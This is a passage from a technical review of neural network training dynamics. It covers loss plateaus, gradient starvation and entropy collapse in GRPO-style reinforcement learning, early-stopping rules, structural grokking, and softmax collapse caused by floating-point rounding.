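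The diagnostics are more convincing in combination. In Sahasrabudhe's main experiment, the loss matched a known floor, the shuffle test showed growing use of the selector, and the curvature was negative, all before the loss dropped. Together, these results are good grounds for continuing a run. For the multiplication network, the loss per digit and the changes to the input show clearly what was missing, but none of the measurements indicates whether the network was getting closer to learning it.

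The shuffle test and loss per token need only a few extra evaluations. Measuring curvature takes more compute, since it requires many gradient calculations per checkpoint. Interventions like Gopalani and Hu's require the most knowledge, because someone has to know the correct attention pattern. Natural text usually has no single correct pattern, and Baherwani and colleagues had to take theirs from a later checkpoint that had already succeeded. An intervention that depends on a later checkpoint can explain a plateau only after it ends.

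### Why a flat curve cannot prove a dead end

A flat training curve can't show that a run has reached a dead end, however long it stays flat, because very slow learning could produce the same curve. In the linear network of the previous section, for example, weaker directions take longer to learn, so a run of any fixed length would end before the network learned a sufficiently weak one.

A step limit can make a slow plateau look like a dead end. To find the highest learning rate that worked for each number of answers, K, Sahasrabudhe counted a run as a failure if it had not converged within 50,000 steps. With 36 answers, a learning rate of 0.002 failed this test, but the paper also reports that a run at that rate escaped the plateau after 68,350 steps.

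Another run, with two selectors, 200 possible answers per string and 200,000 examples, still had a loss of log 200 after 100,000 steps. The relation between dataset size and waiting time fitted on the simpler task predicts a wait of about 65,000 steps. But that prediction extrapolates to a dataset more than five times larger than any used in the fit, and waits varied a lot between seeds. The run may have been stuck, or it may have needed another 50,000 steps.

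Repeating a run gives more information, but how much depends on how plateaus end. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, and N independent runs all stay flat for T steps, then the average wait to escape is longer than about NT/3 steps, with 95% confidence. Ten flat runs of 100,000 steps would rule out an average wait below about 330,000 steps, while a single one would rule out only an average below about 33,000.

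The parity experiments suggest that the chance of escape often changes during training. Almost no run escaped early, because the network had to build up its weights first, and the chance then rose. When the chance rises like this, a flat curve up to step 100,000 shows that the run has not escaped yet, but it is very little evidence of what would happen next.

Proving that training has reached a dead end requires an argument that does not depend on the length of the run. Boursier and Flammarion gave one for ReLU networks trained on three points by showing that no remaining unit could learn the missing part. Limits on what a network can compute may provide another. Sahasrabudhe trained a two-layer linear network on the selector task, and after 30,000 steps its loss was still log K, with no gap in the shuffle test. Such a network can only add the selector's contribution to the string's, but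 the correct answer depends on the combination of the two. This limit is the reason to expect no improvement, because 30,000 flat steps alone are too few to distinguish the linear network from a transformer with a high learning rate.

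## How reinforcement learning loses its signal on easy and very hard tasks

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, after the models have learned from large amounts of text. In the training described so far, every example came with its correct output, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find a good answer itself before training can make that answer more likely. If the model never solves a problem, training has nothing to reinforce, however long it runs.

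Researchers call the model a policy in this setting because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program called a verifier checks each finished answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. It then gives a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such rewards are often less noisy than human ratings, but correct answers may be rare, so the main difficulty is finding them among a huge number of possible responses.

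### Scoring each attempt against its group

Most of the studies in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average of several attempts instead. The model samples G attempts at the same problem, the verifier gives each one a reward r, and each attempt i receives an advantage:

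A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failed one has −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Programs normally add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient.

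If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts give no signal is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The table also shows this chance for larger groups.

| Success rate on the problem | No signal from 8 attempts | From 16 attempts | From 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
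| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

The average success rate over a dataset is a poor guide to how often groups give no signal. If a model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight give no signal, although the average of 50% would suggest that almost none do. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that estimating the share of groups without signal from the average always gives too low a figure when success rates vary. When they trained a model with 9 billion weights on school mathematics problems, 69% of the groups of four gave no signal. They call this gradient starvation, although it involves no competition between features.

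### How a run can look finished

Suppose a model solves 800 of its 1,000 training problems 99% of the time and the other 200 only 0.1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.79 and barely rises, because it has almost nothing left to gain on the easy problems. In one pass with groups of eight attempts per problem, about 62 of the easy problems give some signal, but only one or two of the hard ones do. After ten passes at these rates, the model has made 2,000 groups of attempts at the hard problems, and only about 16 of those groups have affected the weights.

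Training has barely tested whether the model can learn the hard problems, yet the reward curve is flat and the gradient is small, as they would be if the model had learned all it could.

Real training runs lose signal at both extremes. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that as training went on, the model succeeded on every attempt at a growing number of problems, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch had any effect. *GHPO* (2025) estimates that small models, such as those meant to run on a phone or laptop, would probably fail every attempt on more than half of a dataset. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that take many actions and receive a single reward at the end.

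### Entropy collapse

A group of attempts gives a signal only if the attempts differ, and training tends to make them more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when the model favours one 99 to 1. In entropy collapse, entropy falls to nearly zero early in training, and the model then gives almost the same answer each time and stops exploring alternatives.

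Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive why this happens for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for each action. To a first approximation, one update changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a)·A(a)),

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of action a, A(a) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Rewarding an answer the model already favoured therefore lowers the entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. The answers a model favours are often its better ones, so the covariance is usually positive. When Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights, the covariance stayed positive throughout and the entropy kept falling.

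Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 steps, and less than 7% of the improvement came in the last 1,600. They had filtered out the problems on which all eight attempts received the same reward, so problems that gave no training signal were not the direct cause of this slowdown.

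*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how low entropy can produce groups of attempts that give no training signal. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g attempts is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. As a model becomes almost certain of a wrong answer, p and the variance approach zero, and the gradient that could have changed the answer disappears. In the paper's experiments, the models could still solve the problems but did so less often.

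### Whether a model must trade entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple relation between a model's score R on test problems and its entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. Lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.5 adds 1.07a to the score, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only 0.65a. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling, b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of several runs and predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms gave the same curve for the same model.

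Entropy and score both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither affected the other. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the fall in entropy raised the score, or that running out of entropy caused the plateau. Testing either claim requires changing the entropy and measuring what happens to the score.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded a model of 7 billion weights for extra entropy whenever its entropy fell below the level it had before training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the same model trained without this reward. The model without the reward had its entropy collapse, and its score soon levelled off. The rank correlation between entropy and average score also varied widely between tests. It was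 −0.89 on a programming test, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests. If the model had simply traded entropy for skill, the correlation should have been strongly negative in mathematics, the subject it was training on.

These results count against the idea that a model can improve only by giving up entropy, but they don't refute the fitted curve, which describes runs without any control of entropy. Cui and colleagues note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns, and they attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in language models, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

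Several methods slow the collapse in entropy. GRPO normally limits how much one round of updates can raise a token's probability, to a factor of about 1.2. This hardly restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, but one at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. DAPO raised the factor to 1.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. A token whose probability rose by the maximum every round would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 rounds instead of 22. With this change, entropy stopped collapsing, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%.

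Cui and colleagues restrained the few tokens with the highest covariance. The better of their two methods, KL-Cov, penalizes large changes to those tokens. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-weight model's average score from 45.8% to 52.2%, compared with 47.2% for Clip-Higher. The gain for a 7-billion-weight model was only about two points.

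*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that scores fell both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports a run in which Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse but performance still stalled later. A collapse is therefore a useful warning, but a model can stop improving without one.

### Filtering out problems without signal

DAPO also used dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing new problems and discards any on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, until the batch is full of problems that give a signal. When this was added to a 32-billion-weight model's training as the last of five changes, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. The model also needed fewer steps to reach a given score. But DAPO added the changes cumulatively and in only one order, so the eight-point gain may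 depend on the earlier changes.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight used more computation and improved the quantity that training directly maximizes, but did not improve the model's accuracy.

Dynamic sampling fills the batch with informative problems, but it doesn't make hard problems more informative. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the filter discards it on about 85% of visits with 16 attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes giving more attempts to the problems that need them. This takes a lot of compute for very hard problems. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, to get one group with a signal.

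Nie and colleagues instead set the advantage to 1 for every success and −1 for every failure, regardless of the rest of the group, so groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail still produce a gradient. With groups of four, a model trained this way scored 73.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 28.4% for a version of GRPO. The difference held across seven random seeds, but 28.4% is low for a model of this size, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit over a well-tuned run. When all attempts fail, the new rule makes each of them less likely but gives no information about which other answer would be right.

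### When the model never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their model initially could not solve. The model is given a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes, and must write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights using a variant of GRPO and three methods designed for rare rewards, and the reward stayed at zero with all four.

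One of the methods, VinePPO, scores each step of an attempt by whether it makes success more likely, which it estimates by generating several continuations from before and after the step. None of the continuations ever succeeded, so every step scored zero. Another method took its estimates from a stronger model that could already solve the task. This gave a signal on at least half of the steps, but the model being trained began to repeat characters and still never succeeded. All four methods worked on an easier version with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

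Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the same algorithm and changed the training data. They mixed the hard problems with an equal number of smaller problems (five branches of five nodes), and the model learned to solve about 85% of the hard ones. A model trained only on the smaller problems solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill transferred.

Other easy problems did not help. When the easy half had only two branches, the model often tried two branches and then gave an answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up a single connection. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. From that curve alone, training could easily appear to have converged. Recording the reward separately for each type of problem would have revealed the failure, as the loss per digit did for multiplication.

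### A long wait and a sudden rise

Partial credit can also help a model that at first solves none of the tasks. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles in which the model writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in training. A model with 4 billion weights failed the chosen group of puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress.

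They next rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. This reward rose but levelled off after about 100 steps, when almost no program passed all the tests. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

Part of this shape comes from how a rare success feeds back into training. Suppose a model chooses between one correct strategy and one wrong one, with success rate p, and is trained without the division by the standard deviation. The gradient on the choice is proportional to p(1 − p), and so is the amount by which a given change in the weights moves p. The success rate therefore grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². As it rises from 0.1% to 50%, it spends about 89% of the time below 1%. In a real run, the model may also have to wait for its first success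 by chance. Each step in the puzzle experiment had 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.1%, a step would contain less than one success on average.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, which usually means that a network starts to generalize well long after it has fitted its training data. Here, the reward on the training problems was also close to zero before the jump, so the run was more like the plateaus in the previous two sections. A developer who stopped the run after 300 steps of the all-or-nothing reward would have had little reason to expect the jump.

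Partial credit did not work on a harder group of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Training on related puzzles first was an alternative, but the choice of puzzles mattered as much as it did for Prakash and Buvanesh. Practice on recognizing colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involved finding a pattern in the tape, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

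Longer training can also fail because of the training method. Many runs penalize the model for moving away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was at the start of training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this penalty grows as the model changes, and after a few hundred steps it can outweigh the reward and stall the run. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run led to a plateau in some cases and a sharp drop in programming scores in another. Replacing the reference copy with a recent version of the model and resetting the optimizer allowed the model to improve again. Such a stall reflects a balance between reward and penalty, so it isn't evidence that the model has reached its limit. The penalty can't explain the slowdown that Cui and colleagues found, because they trained without it.

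### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out the evidence on both sides. Much of it concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Several studies found that training raised the score on a single attempt but often lowered pass@k for large k. Others found that training raised pass@k substantially, which suggests the models had learned to solve problems they could not solve before.

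The two scores can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 5% of the time before training. If it then solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second, its average score on one attempt would rise from 7.5% to 47.5%, while its average pass@64 would fall from 98% to 50%. Further training on the second problem would have no effect, because every attempt in each group would fail.

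The puzzle experiment is strong evidence that training can do more than sharpen. If the model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate before training was probably below 0.03%. After training, it was nearly 100%. This doesn't prove that the starting probability was zero. Ordinary GRPO alone also did not produce the result, because the model needed partial credit or suitable practice puzzles to start succeeding occasionally.

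The model may still be combining familiar parts in a new way. Sun and colleagues also trained it to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After a long period near zero, its success rate on the basic training tasks again jumped, reaching about 70% at around step 200. It then solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined two features it had practised only separately, such as a rotating box and a moving one. Before training, it had solved almost none of these. Its success rate stayed close to zero on tasks that required a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

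## The rules and limits that end a training run

Whoever trains a network has to decide when to stop, often before the run starts, and usually does so by choosing a stopping rule. Every such rule involves a guess about what the network would have learned if training had continued. Rounding errors can also stop the network from learning while the program is still running.

### Four stopping rules

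Early stopping ends a run when performance on held-out data has not improved for a set time, called the patience. The program works like this:

1. Measure the held-out loss at regular intervals, such as every 100 steps.
2. If the loss is lower than the best value so far, save a checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add the steps since the last measurement to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and return the saved checkpoint.

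The table compares this rule with three others.

| Rule | When learning ends | When the rule is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | The held-out loss has not improved for a set number of steps | No plateau before a useful improvement is longer than the patience |
| Target loss | The loss reaches a chosen value | A network cannot reach that value without the features its task needs |
| Fixed budget | The run has used a set number of steps or tokens | The network learns everything it needs within the budget |
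| Learning rate that decays to zero | The steps become too small to change the network | The schedule leaves enough total movement to learn the slowest feature |

A target loss can end training before the network learns the harder features if an easy feature is very reliable. A feature that is right 99% of the time can remove 92% of the loss, so a network that uses only this feature would meet a target of one tenth of the starting loss.

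A decaying learning rate also limits what a network can learn. In the linear network described earlier, training time is the number of steps times the learning rate, and the second direction reaches half its target at about time 17.7. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, 3,000 steps reach time 30, and the network learns both directions. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.01 to zero, the same 3,000 steps reach only time 15. The second direction is then at about 6% of its target, and the loss curve is flat because the weights have stopped changing.

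Developers of large language models usually fix the number of training tokens in advance and lower the learning rate towards the end, which combines the last two rules. Patience matters less in these runs, because most of the text is new to the model and the average held-out loss keeps falling. But a fixed budget can end training before the model learns a particular skill. Some of the smaller Pythia models, for example, had not learned to continue a repeated sequence when training ended. Cui and colleagues also used a fixed budget for their reinforcement learning runs in 2025.

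### A patience of 1,000 steps on a plateau of 3,000

Suppose a network has to choose between two labels, and an easy feature gives the right one 90% of the time. The held-out loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.33 by step 500, when the network has learned the easy feature. The loss then stays at 0.33 for 3,000 steps, until the network starts to use a harder feature that is always right. By step 4,000 the loss is almost zero.

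With a measurement every 100 steps and a patience of 1,000 steps, the last improvement comes at step 500 and the run ends at step 1,500. The program returns the checkpoint from step 500, whose answers are right 90% of the time. The loss would have started to fall again 2,000 steps later.

A patience of 3,000 would end the run at step 3,500, just before the loss falls. A patience of 3,100 would be enough, but the run would continue until step 7,100, because the program waits another 3,100 steps after the final improvement. Nobody can choose the right patience without knowing how long the plateau will last. On the selector task described earlier, the wait varied from about 1,600 steps to tens of thousands.

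Measurements are noisy, so luck also affects when a run stops. If ten measurements on a plateau differ only by noise, there is a 50% chance that none of the next ten beats the best of them. Two identical networks could therefore stop at very different times. Many programs ignore improvements below a minimum size, which prevents noise from resetting the counter but also discards slow, real progress.

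### Grammar that networks learned after the usual stopping point

Early stopping has led researchers to underestimate what a type of network can learn. Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) concluded that ordinary transformers do not learn the hierarchical rules of grammar, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Both studies used accuracy on held-out sentences of the same kind as the training sentences to decide when to stop training. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, repeated the tests with much longer training.

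One task was to turn a statement into a question, such as "The bird has eaten" into "Has the bird eaten?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb to the front or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). The two rules give different answers for "The bird that can sing has eaten", where moving the first auxiliary would produce a question starting with "can". Both rules fitted the training sentences, but only the hierarchical rule fitted the test sentences.

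In another task, the network had to change the tense of a sentence and choose the right form of the verb. It could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, and again only the test sentences distinguished the two rules. Each of these tasks had 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

The third task used strings of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten levels deep. The network had to choose the correct closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten symbols back. The test strings had patterns of opening and closing brackets that did not occur in the 200,000 training strings.

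Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten random seeds per depth. The runs lasted 300,000 steps, or 400,000 for the bracket task. At the best depth, average accuracy on the new question structures was below 40% when early stopping would have ended the run, and it rose to just under 90% by the end. On the tense task, it rose from below 50% to just under 80%. Earlier studies had reported less than 20% on these tests. Accuracy on the new bracket patterns also kept improving long after ordinary held-out accuracy had levelled off.

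Longer patience would not have fixed the stopping rule these studies used. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so once a network gets every ordinary held-out sentence right, no further improvement can reset the patience counter, and training stops when it runs out. The ordinary sentences also fit both of the rules the network could learn, so a perfect score on them doesn't show which one it follows.

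Longer training didn't help at every depth. Murty and colleagues found that most of the ten seeds eventually passed 80% on the question and tense tests at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. This may partly explain the earlier failures, which came from networks with one to three layers or with 12. Even at the best depth, where several seeds were nearly perfect, the average stayed well below 100%, so someone who trained a single network for 300,000 steps could still have missed the result.

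The researchers measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could reproduce each network's internal computation, and found the closest match at the depth that generalized best. Weight size and attention sparsity increased at all depths, so they did not distinguish the networks that succeeded from those that failed. All the tests used small networks and artificial English or brackets, so the size of the effect in ordinary text is unknown.

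The result is also an exception to the pattern in earlier sections, where networks usually failed to learn the harder feature when an easy one fitted every training label. Here the simple rule fitted all the training sentences, yet many networks later switched to the hierarchical rule, so something other than classification errors must have favoured the switch.

### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

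Murty and colleagues named their finding structural grokking, after grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing that occurs in some simpler tasks. A typical task is addition modulo 113, in which the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on perhaps 40% of the 12,769 pairs. It first memorizes these, while its answers to the rest are little better than guesses. Thousands of steps later, it gets almost all of the rest right.

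In ordinary grokking, poor held-out accuracy shows that the network still has something to learn, so a developer who knows the task is solvable has a reason to continue training. In the grammar experiments, ordinary held-out accuracy was already at its maximum, so it could not show that the network had more to learn.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to competition between two circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into outputs. One memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. The memorizing circuit develops faster, so the network fits the training data first. But the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights.

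Weight decay adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss. If the memorizing circuit needs weights with a norm of 20 to reach a given level of confidence and the general circuit needs a norm of 10, the penalty on the memorizing circuit is four times as large. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even though every training answer is already correct.

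Varma and colleagues first tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing. The strength of each table was the product of two weights, so a small starting value slowed its growth, as in the linear networks described earlier. Grokking appeared when the general table grew more slowly than the memorizing one but was more efficient. When the general table was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, the network generalized without a delay.

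Their account also predicts a critical dataset size below which memorizing requires smaller weights than generalizing. Every new example gives the memorizing circuit more to store, while the general circuit already handles it. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data to produce almost purely general circuits. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not.

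Near the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six clearly generalized only partially by the end of training, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully, so early stopping with any ordinary patience setting would have ended those runs too soon.

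This account is probably incomplete, since grokking can also occur without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits in a similar way. In the grammar experiments, weight size did not predict which depths succeeded, so there is only weak evidence that networks learned the hierarchical rule because it needs smaller weights than the simple one.

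### A delay of any length

A delay of this kind can be calculated for a linear model. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study linear regression with weight decay, using a model with more weights than training examples. They prove that the model can fit its training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and eventually generalize.

In the simplest case, the correct output is always zero. The model starts with random weights, so its first answers are random. Training quickly corrects the combinations of weights that affect the model's output on the training examples, but other combinations affect only its output on new examples and receive no gradient from the data. Only weight decay changes these, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Shrinking them tenfold takes about 2.3/(ηλ) steps. That is about 23,000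 steps if η and λ are both 0.01, and 230,000 if λ is 0.001 instead.

Weak enough weight decay can make the delay longer than any chosen patience. During the delay, the model only has to lose the random weights it started with, so the cause is not a feature that is hard to learn. Xu and colleagues conclude that tuning the settings can shorten or remove the delay, so training for longer is not the only remedy. Their proof covers only linear models, but their experiments with small nonlinear networks showed the same dependence on the settings.

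### Rounding errors that stop learning

Without weight decay, networks often never generalize on these tasks, however long they train. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this to rounding errors in softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities.

In exact arithmetic, the probability of the correct label, 1/(1 + e^−m), stays below 1 however large the margin m becomes, so some gradient always remains. But computers store numbers with limited precision. When m is 17, e^−m is about 0.00000004, and adding this to 1 in the common 32-bit format gives exactly 1. The computed probability is then 1 and the loss is zero, as is the gradient that would raise the correct output further. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

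Margins become this large because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower the loss by scaling up all its outputs, which raises its confidence but changes none of its answers. In a two-layer network without bias terms, making every weight 10% larger raises every margin by 21%. The researchers found that once the network classified every example correctly, updates mostly enlarged the existing weights, especially in the output layer. The weights grow until rounding removes the gradient, including any part of it that would have helped the network learn the general rule.

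The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the network trained on 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. With more data, the network began to generalize, then stopped when the collapse set in. Calculating softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. The researchers also took a network that was generalizing and removed the gradient for the correct answers at epoch 6,000, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

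### Remedies for the collapse

StableMax, one of two remedies proposed by Prieto and colleagues, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, which is x + 1 for positive outputs and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. If the two outputs are 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷, but the StableMax values of 21 and 1/21 differ by a factor of only 441. With StableMax, networks generalized on three standard grokking tasks without weight decay. The total size of their weights grew as they generalized, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

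The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that would only scale the weights up or down. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of memorization first. On addition, the method was also faster than the best weight decay setting.

These results are good evidence about the cause in small arithmetic tasks, but the remedies helped much less on ordinary data, as the accuracies below show. The three image datasets have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes of photographs. For text, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's five most likely.

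| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

StableMax lost more than eight points on text, and ⊥Grad clearly helped only on CIFAR-100. The explanation could still be correct, because both methods change more than the rounding, and these networks may never have reached the margins at which rounding matters.

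Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show how to correct the rounding without replacing softmax. Ordinary programs calculate the gradient for the correct output as 1/(1 + e^−m) − 1, which rounds to zero when m is large. Calculating it in the equivalent form −e^−m/(1 + e^−m) preserves the small value because the numerator keeps e^−m separate from 1.

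They also found that the collapse can reduce accuracy as well as halt progress. Adam, an optimizer, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average shrinks while the gradients are almost zero, so when a few examples slip back below the limit and their gradients return, the next update is enormous. On one task without weight decay, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had reached 61% test accuracy when the margins hit the limit at about step 1,250. Its accuracy then dropped to 23%, while a network trained with the corrected formula continued to 85%.

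On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected formula reached 100% test accuracy, compared with 94% for the ordinary formula and 97% for StableMax. Results for the ordinary formula and StableMax varied by about five points between seeds, so they don't establish that StableMax was better than the ordinary formula or worse than the corrected one.

How often softmax collapse matters outside such tasks depends partly on number format. Barron and colleagues put the limiting margin at about 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning. A margin of 5.5 corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%, so a program that calculates its loss in bf16 can lose gradients from predictions that are not especially extreme. But the researchers say the margins in their experiments are uncommon in large-scale training, so softmax collapse is unlikely to explain a plateau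 in a large model unless measurements show that its margins reach the limit.

Correcting softmax leaves other numerical limits in place. Prieto and colleagues found that, with plain gradient descent, a growing share of updates became too small to change the stored weights. The network could in principle have kept learning, but running the same program for longer would not have helped.

### Why longer training is not always better

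Training every network for much longer would be expensive, and there is limited evidence that it would often help. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets. In their reading of the literature, attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Researchers had produced it with other kinds of data, but only by starting from unusually large weights, and the delay before generalization generally shrank as the dataset grew.

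Jeffares and van der Schaar's claim depends on what counts as grokking. Xu and colleagues cite several reports of it in large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after ordinary validation accuracy has levelled off, citing the grammar experiments as an example. The sharp jump from memorizing to generalizing may be rare in practice, while slower gains on data unlike the training set may be more common. A developer would need to measure those gains directly, because they could occur without the jump.

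Networks can also lose generalization that they have already gained. Varma and colleagues took networks with 100% test accuracy on modular addition and trained them further on a small subset of the data. When the subset was below the critical dataset size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. Their theory predicts this drop, because memorizing so few examples required smaller weights than keeping the general rule. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. The loss came from the change of dataset, so the experiment shows a risk of further training on narrow data, not of longer training on the same data.

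Very low loss may be a problem even if the data stay the same. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features. They show that if a two-layer network trains indefinitely on data with an XOR-like pattern, the other features become negligible compared with the few learned at the start. The proof requires very small starting weights and an assumption about how a four-unit version of the network converges, which they checked by experiment.

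They then trained an image network on pairs of a handwritten digit and a photograph, similar to those used by Shah and colleagues. In training, each of the ten digits always appeared with the same class of photograph. At several points, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple readout to identify the photographs from its last layer, using test images in which digits and photographs no longer matched. The readout's accuracy peaked at about 45%, while the same kind of network reached about 90% when trained on photographs alone.

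With a small penalty on its weights, the readout lost about eight points of accuracy between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty, its accuracy did not fall, but it needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs had probably become weaker relative to the digits without disappearing. An earlier checkpoint might therefore be a better starting point than the final one for adapting a network to a new task. This applies most clearly when a shortcut fits the training labels perfectly, as it did here.

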